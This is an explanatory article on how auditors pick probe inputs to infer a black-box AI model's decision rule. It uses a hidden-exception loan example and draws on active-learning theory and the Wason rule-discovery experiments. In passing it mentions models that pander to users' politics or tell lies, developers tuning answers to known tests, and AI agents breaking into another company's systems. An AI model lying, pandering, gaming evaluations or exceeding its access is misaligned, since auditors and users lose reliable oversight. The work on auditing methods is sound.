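# How people choose test inputs to discover what an AI model does

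## What probing a model means and how its success is measured

An AI model takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question typed into a chatbot, and returns an output, such as a decision, a label or a page of text. The model's decision rule is the actual relation between its inputs and outputs. Programmers wrote the rules of older software themselves, but a trained model learns its rule from data, and its developers may be unable to state it. Regulators, journalists, researchers and the developers' testers still need to know what the model does. One way to find out is to give it inputs and infer the rule from the outputs.

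An auditor is anyone who chooses inputs to a model in order to learn something from its responses. Each such input is called a probe input, or probe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to observe a system's behaviour on queries of the auditor's choice without examining its inner workings. Anyone who types questions into a chatbot has this kind of access. The query budget is the number of inputs the auditor may submit. It is always finite, if only because somebody has to pay for the queries and read the outputs.

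Auditors get their inputs in three ways. A fixed test set is chosen before testing begins and does not change in response to the results. One example is AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Random sampling means drawing inputs by chance from a stated population, such as last year's loan applicants. In self-directed probing, a person chooses each input, usually based on the outputs so far. Only this method lets the auditor change course partway through testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) makes a similar distinction mathematically, between a passive evaluator, who draws every input independently from one distribution, and an adaptive evaluator, who may base each query on all the earlier queries and answers. The three categories overlap somewhat in practice, since a fixed test set may have begun as a random sample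 or as a record of someone's best probes.

### A loan model with a hidden exception

In an invented example, a lender asks applicants for their income, age, occupation, postal district and loan size on a form. It tells the public that income alone decides who gets a loan. Its model approves applicants who earn $40,000 or more and refuses the rest, except that it refuses everyone from one postal district, whatever they earn. This exception changes the decision for the 1 applicant in 1,000 who lives there and earns enough to qualify. An auditor with black-box access has read the form and the public statement, but doesn't know about the $40,000 threshold or the exception.

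A sensible first probe is an applicant who ought to succeed under any reasonable rule: a 40-year-old teacher who earns $80,000 a year and lives in a district the auditor knows. The model approves. The auditor then changes only the income, to $20,000, and the model refuses, so income made the difference. The third probe uses an income in between, say $50,000. If the model approves, the threshold is between $20,000 and $50,000, and each further probe at the midpoint halves that range.

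The auditor can soon write down a nearly correct rule: the model approves people who earn about $40,000 or more. But all the probes behind this rule came from the same postal district. The auditor had to keep the other fields the same to interpret the second answer, and doing so also hid the exception.

Psychologists who study hypothesis testing call a probe a positive test if the current hypothesis predicts that it will show the behaviour in question, and a negative test if the hypothesis predicts that it will not. If the behaviour is approval, an applicant on $60,000 is a positive test of the auditor's rule and an applicant on $30,000 is a negative test. Only a positive test can expose this exception, because a low earner from the odd district is refused, just as the rule predicts. But the applicant must also come from that district, and nothing in the first three answers points to it.

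### Recovering a rule, finding errors, estimating a rate

So far the auditor has been trying to recover the decision rule, which requires no view of what the model ought to do. An auditor may instead want to find errors, or to estimate how often they occur among real applicants. Both goals require a procedure, which testers call an oracle, for deciding whether an output is a failure. For the loan model, the lender's own statement can serve as the oracle. A refusal is then an error if someone from elsewhere with the same income would have got the loan.

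Software engineers have long distinguished searching for errors from estimating how often they occur. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the search "debug testing", which deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. This requires inputs that match real users' demands, or a justified correction for any mismatch.

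Suppose the auditor gets a tip about the postal district and uses 50 of 100 probes on well-paid applicants who live there, drawing the other 50 at random from everybody else. The model wrongly refuses all 50 from the district and makes no error on the rest. The search for errors was very successful, but using its results to estimate how often the model errs gives 50%, which is 500 times the true figure. *Active Testing* (2021) describes the same bias in machine learning. A tester who picks the inputs on which a model is least certain will probably overestimate its average loss, because those inputs tend to be harder than average.

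Weighting the results can correct the estimate. If the auditor knows that well-paid residents of the district make up 0.1% of applicants, the estimate becomes 0.001 × 50/50 + 0.999 × 0/50 = 0.001. Zhao identifies the general method as importance sampling, in which the auditor tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweights the outcomes. Calculating the weights requires knowing how likely each input was to be chosen for the test, which a person following a hunch seldom knows. This makes it hard to estimate rates from self-directed probing unless the auditor also draws a random sample.

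Random sampling, by contrast, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But most random applicants earn far more or far less than $40,000, so the auditor learns little from them about where the threshold lies, and the exception turns up only once in 1,000 draws on average. A run of tests without a failure is also weak evidence when failures are this rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 2,000, after 520 tests without a failure. The likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still put about 44% on the higher rate.

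Counting errors can also give a misleading picture of how much they matter. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use, on average. By a simple calculation, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

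Finding failures and estimating how often they occur are usually separate aims, but there are exceptions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which concerns autonomous vehicles, points to research in which tests sampled from real use may be better than directed tests at finding bugs. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents a sampling method designed to estimate a neural network's accuracy and find many of its failures in the same run. The testing has to be designed for both aims, because an auditor who sets out only to find errors cannot convert the count into an error rate afterwards.

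Any measured rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. Kaur argues that an evaluation's results depend jointly on the model, how testers elicit failures, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling. Two auditors can therefore report different rates for the same unchanged model without either having made a mistake. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which describes a method for auditing the fairness of language models with a small number of queries, similarly limits its error bounds to one metric, one distribution of inputs and one moment in time.

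### Measuring what the auditor has learned

The most direct way to check whether people understand a model is to have them predict its output. Simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs for which a person does this correctly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) defines this ability on new examples, which matters because people could answer old ones from memory. In a typical procedure, used by Baer, Zhang and colleagues in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a simulated AI's decision in 20 cases, learning the answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Only the second 20 counted. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also uses a counterfactual version, in which people predict what the model will do with an edited copy of an input. This is closer to what the loan auditor did by changing one field at a time.

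An auditor who believes that the loan model approves everyone earning $40,000 or more, and doesn't know about the exception in one district, will predict 99.9% of random applicants correctly. The same auditor would score zero on a test made up entirely of well-paid people from that district. Reports of simulation accuracy should therefore state the population tested. They should also give a baseline, because if the lender approves 80% of applicants, a person who predicts approval every time scores 80%.

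Asking participants to state the rule catches some of what prediction misses. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but then described the wrong pattern. However, stated rules are awkward to score. "Income of $40,000 or more" is wrong as a complete description of the loan model but right about 999 applicants in 1,000, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether to score a statement on its completeness or on how many applicants it gets right.

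When the rule contains a number, the distance between the estimate and the true threshold is a finer measure than right or wrong. If the true threshold is $40,000, an estimate of $41,000 is off by $1,000. The number of wrong predictions this error causes depends on how many applicants earn between the two figures. If 1% do, it causes ten times as many wrong predictions as missing the exception entirely.

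When the goal is to find errors, the natural measure is failure yield, the number of distinct errors found per probe or per hour. Fifty refusals from one postal district count as one error because they have a single cause. The choice between probes and hours also matters, because a script that submits thousands of random applicants may have a low yield per probe but a good one per hour.

Researchers can check a stated rule or threshold only if they know the true one. They can simulate the model, as Baer and colleagues did, or they can deliberately train a behaviour into a model, called a planted behaviour, and compare auditors' findings with it.

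These scores do not show why one auditor did better than another. If people who choose their own probes find a better rule than people who see random applicants, they may have picked more informative applicants, or choosing may have made them think harder. The yoked control separates these possibilities. As Gureckis and Markant (2012) describe it in *Self-Directed Learning*, one participant chooses the examples and a second participant sees the same sequence. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains how to interpret the results when there is also a random group. If the choosers and their yoked partners do equally well and both beat the random group, the benefit came from the examples. If the choosers also beat their yoked partners, choosing itself contributed something.

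The cause of a gap between choosers and their yoked partners is harder to identify. Gureckis and Markant warn that yoked partners may be less engaged, or may lag behind because they do not know what is coming. The choice of examples can also put them at a disadvantage. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postal district will submit pairs of applicants who differ only in district, all of them aged 40. A yoked partner who suspects age learns nothing about age from these pairs. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias and offer it as an alternative to explanations based on motivation and attention. *Do it yourself* adds that, for a rational learner, watching is as informative as doing if the other person tests the learner's hypotheses or better ones. The gap may therefore come from how well the examples fit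 the chooser's ideas, even if the chooser has no extra effort or interest.

### Whether black-box access is enough

All of this takes for granted that inputs and outputs give an auditor enough to work with. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, deny it. They set black-box access against grey-box access, which adds limited internal information such as the probabilities behind an output; white-box access, which opens up the model's weights and everything it computes, and allows further training; and outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders who examine the leading systems often get black-box access only, at the developer's discretion. Sometimes they get less. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems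 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The critics' central argument is that possible inputs vastly outnumber any query budget. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, no finite set of answers guarantees anything about untried inputs. Ten thousand approvals of well-paid applicants from other districts would not reveal the loan model's exception. Casper and colleagues add that evaluators have to pick relevant inputs using heuristics, which bias the results; that an auditor cannot test an output filter separately from the model behind it; and that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it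 without fixing the flaw. As an example of what access to internals could offer, they describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor could check whether the model's internal state represents those politics at all. If it does not, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a series of transcripts that show none.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI tools for lawyers, also concludes that failure rates measured through a black box are lower bounds on the true rates, since the tester can count only failures visible in the output. This is reasonable for a representative sample, but hand-picked probes can give a rate far above the true one, as the 50% figure for the loan model shows.

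Cen and Alur argue for querying the model itself because the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. Inspecting any of these therefore cannot settle how the released model behaves, while a query gives direct evidence about it. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to examine every component as well. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen, such as an application from a district where no one has applied before. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a minimum and concede that it cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their argument does not resolve the critics' point about untried inputs, but it does answer proposals to give auditors documents instead of queries.

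How much limited access to a model hinders an audit seems to depend on the audit's aim. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see and how many queries they had. When the task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, seeing the model's internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. When the task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, an auditor that received only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. For detecting lies told by large language models, 100 transcripts with one layer of internals did slightly better on average than 3,000 transcripts without internals. The queries in the two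 classifier tasks were drawn at random, and Goyal and colleagues list adaptive choice of queries among the things still to vary, so their figures don't show how far a person who picks each input could make up for missing access.

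## What theory says about the number of probes a rule requires

Choosing probes can save an auditor a great deal of work or almost none, depending mainly on the shape of the rule. In the loan model, an auditor can narrow down the income threshold step by step, but can find the excluded postal district only when a probe happens to land there.

### Finding a threshold

On an income scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100,000, the loan model's threshold is 0.4. The auditor assumes that the model approves everyone above some point and refuses everyone below it. The auditor bisects the whole scale, starting at 0.5, where the model approves, and after ten probes knows that the threshold is between $39,941 and $40,039, a range of 1/1,024 of the scale. Castro, Kalish and colleagues give the general result in *Human Active Learning*: after n bisecting probes, the midpoint of the remaining interval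 differs from the threshold by at most 2^−(n+1), which is about $49 for ten probes.

A fixed test set of evenly spaced incomes would need 1,023 probes to leave gaps of 1/1,024 of the scale. Random probes would need about twice as many. A set of n random probes cuts the scale into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 1), but the threshold is more likely to fall in a wide piece than in a narrow one, so the piece that contains it has an expected length of about 2/(n + 1). Setting this equal to 1/1,024 gives 2,047 probes. Each further decimal place of precision requires ten times as many random probes, but only three or four more bisecting ones.

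Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* measures accuracy by the share of a population that a rule misclassifies, which is often what an auditor cares about. Getting this share below 1 in 1,000 takes on the order of 1,000 random labelled cases. But an auditor who has the files of 1,000 past applicants can sort them by income and bisect the list, which takes only ten queries to work out the model's decision on all of them.

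The saving depends on the model having a single threshold. After the first approval at $50,000, the bisecting auditor never submits a higher income. If the model also refused everyone between $60,000 and $70,000, the auditor would locate the threshold precisely but miss the second band of refusals. Incomes drawn evenly from the scale would fall in that band one time in ten.

### When some answers are wrong

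Many models, including most chatbots, can give different answers to the same input. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, plain bisection becomes unreliable. A single wrong answer makes the auditor discard the half that contains the threshold, and the procedure never returns to it. With ε = 0.1, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

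Castro and colleagues describe a remedy that goes back to Horstein, in which the auditor keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold. Each probe goes to the median of that distribution. With ε = 0.1, an approval at $50,000 puts 90% of the probability below that figure, and the new median is about $27,800. If the model refuses there, the probability of a threshold above $50,000 rises from 10% to 18%, because the refusal makes it more likely that the earlier approval was a mistake. The third probe goes to about $40,100. A mistaken answer can still mislead the auditor for a while, but later answers can outweigh it.

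For a version of this method that restricts probes to a grid, the expected error after n probes is at most 2(√(1/2 + √(ε(1−ε))))^n. Castro and colleagues also show that with random probes, the worst-case expected error is at least ¼ × ((1+2ε)/(1−2ε))^(2ε) × 1/(n+1), no matter how the auditor analyses them. The table applies both formulas to a target error of 0.001, or $100 on the loan scale.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Bisecting probes that are sure to be enough | Random probes below which no method can be sure |
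|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 249 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 255 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 271 |
| 0.2 | 145 | 350 |
| 0.4 | 1,498 | 1,449 |

The comparison understates bisection's advantage, because the middle column gives the most probes bisection could need and the right-hand column gives the fewest random probing could need. With no noise, for instance, bisection needs nine probes to guarantee this error, not 22. At the highest noise level, the formulas no longer show an advantage for choosing probes at this accuracy, but the advantage returns if the auditor wants more precision. For an error of 0.0001 at the same noise level, 1,951 bisecting probes are enough, while random probing needs at least 14,498. When Castro and colleagues gave the task to people, the participants gained from choosing their probes at low noise, but less than the algorithm did.

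The independence assumption matters because a model that always returns the same output for the same input will repeat an odd answer every time, so the auditor cannot average it away. An answer that looks like noise may then be part of the decision rule.

### Rules made of many yes/no features

Suppose a lender's form has 20 yes/no questions, and the model approves only applicants who give particular answers to several of them. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) ways to fill in the form, but an auditor who already has one approved application needs only 20 more probes to find which answers the model requires.

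*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the standard terms for problems like this. In a membership query, the learner submits one case and finds out whether it falls under the rule. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a proposed rule and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, which is a case the proposed rule gets wrong. An auditor with black-box access can make only membership queries.

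The auditor makes 20 copies of the approved application and changes a different answer in each. If the model refuses a copy, the rule requires the original answer to that question. If the model still approves it, the rule does not. The result depends only on the changed answer because the other 19 stay the same. No method can guarantee finding the rule in fewer than 20 tests. The rule might require any subset of the 20 answers, which makes 2^20 candidate rules, and in the worst case a yes-or-no reply rules out at most half of those remaining. An auditor who expects only two or three requirements can try changing ten answers at once, since an approval would show that the rule requires none of those ten.

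Finding the first approved application can require most of the probes. If the rule requires five particular answers, one random form in 32 will pass, but if it requires all 20, only one of the roughly one million possible forms will. Angluin shows that identifying a rule true of only one case among 2^n can take 2^n − 1 queries, because each refusal eliminates only one candidate rule. An auditor of a real lender can often avoid this search by starting from the application of somebody who got a loan.

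Changing one answer at a time fails when features interact. Suppose the model requires either a permanent job or a guarantor, and the approved applicant has both. The model still approves when the auditor removes the job alone or the guarantor alone, so neither appears to matter, and the auditor's rule will wrongly predict approval for people who have neither. Changing every pair of answers would expose the mistake but take 190 more probes, and changing every set of three would take another 1,140. The result also depends on the starting case. In the original loan model, an auditor who starts from a low earner can try every postal district without seeing any effect.

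A counterexample, such as a refused applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor, would help a lot. The auditor can add the job and the guarantor separately, and two approvals show that either is enough. Angluin uses membership and equivalence queries together for rules with such alternatives. If nobody can answer an equivalence query, Angluin suggests that the learner instead compare the draft rule with the true answers on random cases until one disagrees. If the draft is wrong about 1% of applicants, the chance that 300 random checks all agree with it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This suggests that a human auditor can build the rule from chosen probes and then test it on random ones.

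All these counts assume that the true rule belongs to the class of rules the auditor has in mind, and they change if that class does. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys results on how many queries different classes require and lists eight measures of a class's difficulty.

### Exceptions that leave no trail

Suppose there are 1,000 postal districts of equal size, the model excludes one of them, and the auditor submits only well-paid applicants. If the auditor picks districts at random, 300 probes miss the excluded district with probability 0.999^300, or 0.74. A 95% chance of hitting it takes 2,995 probes. An auditor who works down the list without repeating a district reaches 95% after 950 probes, and needs about 500 on average, compared with 1,000 for random picking. This saving is useful but much smaller than the 200-fold saving on the threshold, and it depends on the auditor thinking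 to vary the district.

Dasgupta shows why choosing probes more cleverly would not help. One rule might approve everybody, while each of 1,000 rivals refuses one small group, with no overlap between the groups. An approval eliminates only the rival that refuses the group the probe came from. If one of the rivals is chosen at random, an auditor has to probe about half the groups to have an even chance of identifying it.

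The choice of probes matters again once one has landed in the exception, if the exception has edges to find. Suppose the model refuses a $100-wide band of incomes somewhere above the threshold. Probes at intervals of $100 will eventually land in it, after as many as several hundred approvals. The auditor then knows that each edge lies within $100 of the refused income, and seven bisecting probes on each side locate it to within a dollar. The search is therefore slow until the first refusal, taking longer the rarer the exception is, and then fast almost regardless of rarity.

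Inputs from outside the usual population can sometimes shorten the slow phase. In an example of Dasgupta's, almost all cases lie on one circle, and the rule cuts off a tiny slice of it. A few unusual cases lie on a second circle, which the same rule divides exactly in half. Bisection on the second circle quickly finds the direction of the cut, which shows where to look for the slice on the first. An auditor who can compose any input can use such cases even if no real applicant resembles them. But this works only because one simple rule governs both circles. If a model arbitrarily excludes one postal district, inputs from outside that district won't reveal the exclusion.

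*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) presents a method for choosing probes that never needs more labels than the usual bound for random sampling, and needs exponentially fewer for some rules and populations. The guarantee doesn't cover probes that people choose in their own way, as when the loan auditor takes every applicant from one familiar district.

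### Which probe is worth most

Bisection is a special case of a method that works for any set of candidate rules. The auditor gives each candidate a probability p and measures the remaining uncertainty in bits as the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. The expected information gain of a probe is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose the auditor has narrowed the loan threshold to between $20,000 and $50,000 and considers each of the 30 $1,000-wide brackets equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. A probe at $35,000 leaves 15 brackets whatever the answer, and log₂ 15 is 3.91, so the gain is 1 bit. A probe at $47,000 has a 90% chance of approval, which leaves 27 brackets, and a 10% chance of refusal, which leaves three. The average entropy afterwards is 0.9 × 4.75 + 0.1 × 1.58, or 4.44 bits, so the gain is 0.47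 bits. This gain is smaller because the more informative answer, a refusal, is unlikely.

By the same calculation, searching for exceptions has a low value. If the auditor sees a 10% chance that the model excludes one district out of 1,000, the chance that it excludes any particular district is 1 in 10,000. Submitting a well-paid applicant from that district then has an expected information gain of about 0.0015 bits. If a tip raises the chance that the district is excluded to 50%, the expected gain rises to one bit. Background knowledge therefore matters a great deal, which is one reason a person who understands the subject might choose better probes than a program that does not.

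Information gain does not measure how useful the information is to an auditor. Every bisection of the income range gains 1 bit, including one that decides between thresholds of $40,000 and $40,001. With incomes in whole dollars, an auditor who always picked the most informative probe would use about 17 probes to find the exact threshold before checking any district. An auditor who cares more about finding a hidden exclusion than about the exact threshold has to weight the outcomes by importance, and the formula does not supply those weights.

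### Error rates from chosen probes

Importance sampling can correct an error rate from hand-picked probes if the auditor knows each case's probability of being chosen for the test. The auditor weights each result by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

A person can know these probabilities by using a random procedure to choose the probes. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin before each probe. On heads, they submit a well-paid applicant from the suspect district, and on tails, an applicant drawn at random from the whole population. Well-paid residents of the district make up 0.1% of the population and 50.05% of the probes, so each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. Everyone else gets a weight of 2. In 100 probes the auditor can expect about 50 wrongful refusals, and the estimate comes to about 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, which is correct.

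Now suppose the tip named the wrong district. The excluded applicants can then enter the test only through the random draws, where each carries a weight of 2. In about 95% of audits with 100 probes, none turns up and the estimate is zero. In the other 5%, the estimate is 2% or more. The estimates still average 0.1% over many audits, but a single audit is not much use. If the auditor had skipped the coin and followed the tip every time, the excluded applicants could never have been tested, and no weighting could have corrected for that.

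Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, state that a test of action sequences must give a positive probability to every combination of situation and action that will occur in use. If it leaves one out, more data from the same test will not fill the gap. Their error bound grows with the sum of d²/q over all combinations, where d is a combination's frequency in use and q its frequency in the test. The sum has its minimum, 1, when the two frequencies match for every combination, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero for any combination that occurs in use.

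### Random testing against testing by groups

Software testers have a related choice between drawing inputs at random and partition testing, in which they divide the inputs into groups that seem likely to behave alike and test some from each. In the 1980s, Duran and Ntafos ran simulations in which random testing did nearly as well as partition testing. Weyuker and Jeng later showed analytically that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse or the same, depending on how the inputs that cause failures are distributed across the groups.

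Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs and the tester has 100 probes. Random testing finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Now suppose the tester splits the inputs into two groups and gives each 50 probes. If one group contains 2% of the inputs and all the failures, half of that group fails, and the tester is practically certain to find a failure. But if the small group contains no failures, its 50 probes find nothing and the chance drops to 40%. Dividing the probes in proportion to group size removes this risk, since it never does worse than random testing, but it brings little gain in the second case, where the chance stays at 63%.

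Testing on a hunch is like using an extreme partition, in which one suspicious group gets most of the probes. How well this works depends on whether failures are concentrated in that group. Neither the number of probes nor the tester's confidence can make up for a bad grouping.

### Algorithms that choose audit queries

Recent algorithms give some idea of what well-chosen test inputs can achieve on realistic models, and so of what people might hope to achieve. Most of this work estimates a specified quantity rather than trying to recover a whole rule.

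Random sampling is the baseline. Goyal and colleagues gave their auditing networks 4 to 100 random queries per fairness estimate, half from each of two groups. If a model gives a positive output for about half of each group, a simple estimate of the gap between the groups' positive rates from n such queries has a standard error of about 1/√n. That is 10 percentage points with 100 queries, and reducing it to 2 points takes 2,500. The auditing networks had an advantage over this simple estimate because they had trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers whose true gaps were known.

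*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the theory of choosing queries for this purpose. It gives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries an optimal method needs to estimate the gap. It also sets a stricter goal, manipulation-proofness, in case a company alters its model after the audit.

*Audit Me If You Can* turns the idea into a practical method for language models, called BAFA, which compares how well a model ranks cases for two groups. For toxic comments, a group's score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After each batch of queries, BAFA trains two small language models that agree closely with the answers so far, pushing one towards the largest possible gap between the groups' scores and the other towards the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which the two models disagree most, because those answers should narrow the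 range of possible gaps fastest.

The tests covered a comment classifier with a deliberately large bias and GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target. The middle column is for runs in which the program used the same small models to analyse a random sample instead of choosing the queries.

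| Model and target error | Random sample within groups | Same kind of sample, analysed with small models | Queries chosen by BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Comments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

Most of the 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row comes from better analysis. The small models alone cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries cuts it by a further factor of about three. In the other rows, choosing the queries cuts the number by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The random baseline in the first row is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. Meeting the looser target for the biographies means little, because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor could have met it by guessing zero without making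 any queries. On GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA would not have helped a person limited to 50 queries, because it did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120. This was probably because its small models were a poor match for the large one.

Li and colleagues study agents, AI systems that take a series of actions, so each probe is a complete trial run. The auditor has records of an older system and wants to know how well a new one will perform on average. Their method, CAD, estimates which situations the new agent will reach often but the records rarely cover. It directs trial runs towards those situations and revises its plan in three rounds. The fairest comparison is with running the new agent unguided, since this samples situations as they will occur in use. In a small grid world with 100 recorded runs, five runs planned by CAD gave a mean squared error of 0.085, against 0.744 for five runs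 of the agent itself and 8.494 for five runs of random actions. With 200 runs, the first two errors were almost equal, at 0.004 and 0.006.

The pattern was similar in a driving simulator built on real traffic recordings. With 1,000 recorded runs and 50 new ones, CAD's typical error was about half that of running the new driving system, but with 200 new runs the difference nearly disappeared. In one setting, with 500 recorded runs and 100 new ones, running the system itself did slightly better. Li and colleagues thus find that choosing probes helps most when probes are few and existing records leave large gaps.

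These numbers are an imperfect yardstick for people, because the methods rely on somebody deciding beforehand which groups to compare and what counts as good performance. BAFA selects from a pool of about 50,000 texts that already have correct answers and group labels, and CAD needs a score for every action. A fairness audit of the loan model that compares men and women could measure the gap between them very efficiently without ever comparing two postal districts.

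## How people choose tests for a hypothesis: laboratory studies

People usually start from a single guess and choose probes to check it, whereas bisection and related methods start from a list of candidate rules. Psychologists have studied how people do this since 1960, mostly with a puzzle in which a participant proposes sets of three numbers and is told only whether each set fits a hidden rule. An auditor with black-box access is in much the same position, except that a trained model gives the answers.

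### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. The experimenter told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

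Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the task with language models, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule. The figure of six is the relevant one for auditing, because the other 15 succeeded only after the experimenter had rejected at least one of their rules, and nobody does that for an auditor who writes up the wrong rule.

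One 19-year-old student began like this:

| Numbers she tried | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | The same | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Yes |

She then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. Every answer had been "yes" because the actual rule only required the numbers to go up, so any other set that went up by two would have gotten a "yes" too. The fourth set showed her that the numbers need not be even, but it also went up by two.

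After the experimenter rejected this rule, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She then tried 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6 and announced a rule about equal differences, which is nearly the same rule in other words. She got her only "no" for 12, 8, 4, and her next announcement still required equal steps. She then tried 1, 4, 9, the first set with unequal steps, and found the rule after ten sets, four wrong announcements and 17 minutes.

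The "no" she received was of limited use. Someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two" already expects a "no" for falling numbers, so hearing it doesn't change the belief. As Wason points out, only a "yes" to a set that the guess excludes can show that the guess is too narrow.

Students whose first announced rule was correct had tried more sets that conflicted with reasons they had written down. Their average ratio of conflicting to compatible sets was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for students whose first announcement was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 students who were wrong had tried no conflicting sets. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.7. For 18 of the 22 who were wrong, the reason they gave for their first set reappeared as all or part of the rule they announced.

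Some of this may reflect the instructions, which asked students to find the rule with the minimum number of sets. Wason also concedes that students used to number-series puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. But the sets they chose were uninformative. Three different numbers drawn at random from a wide range are in increasing order one time in six, and almost any such increasing set would have refuted "increasing by two". Four random sets, about as many as the unsuccessful students tried, would have had a 52% chance of including at least one increasing set. Refuting a guess is not enough to find the rule, but most of these students had not refuted a guess before they announced a rule.

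### When a positive test can refute a guess

Wason thought that people needed to be more willing to try to prove themselves wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that his task cannot show whether people are unwilling to do this. The students made positive tests, which are not necessarily attempts to confirm anything. "Seeking disconfirmation" can mean trying cases that the hypothesis says will lack the property, or trying the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In Wason's task these are the same cases, because he chose a rule broader than the guesses that 2, 4, 6 suggests. With other rules they can differ, as the table shows for a person who guesses "increasing by two".

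| True rule | Compared with the guess | A positive test that refutes the guess | A negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | None exists | 2, 4, 7 (answer: yes) |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | 4, 6, 2 (answer: yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Narrower | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | None exists |

If the guess and the true rule have no cases in common, every positive test refutes the guess. Rossi and colleagues created this situation by telling participants that 2, 4, 6 did not fit the rule, which was "decreasing numbers". According to Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, participants often guessed "ascending odd numbers", tried positive tests such as 3, 5, 7 and were told "no". More than half found the rule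 at their first attempt, against about 20% in the usual version.

A person testing a guess can't know which row of the table applies. Klayman and Ha show that it helps to estimate how common the property is and how many cases the guess covers. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and an auditor's guess covers 100 applicants, 50 of whom the model refuses. A positive test drawn at random from the auditor's 100 refutes the guess with probability 50/100, or 0.5. A negative test drawn at random from the other 900 refutes it with probability 50/900, or about 0.06. On average, the auditor needs two positive tests to get the first refutation, or about 18 negative ones.

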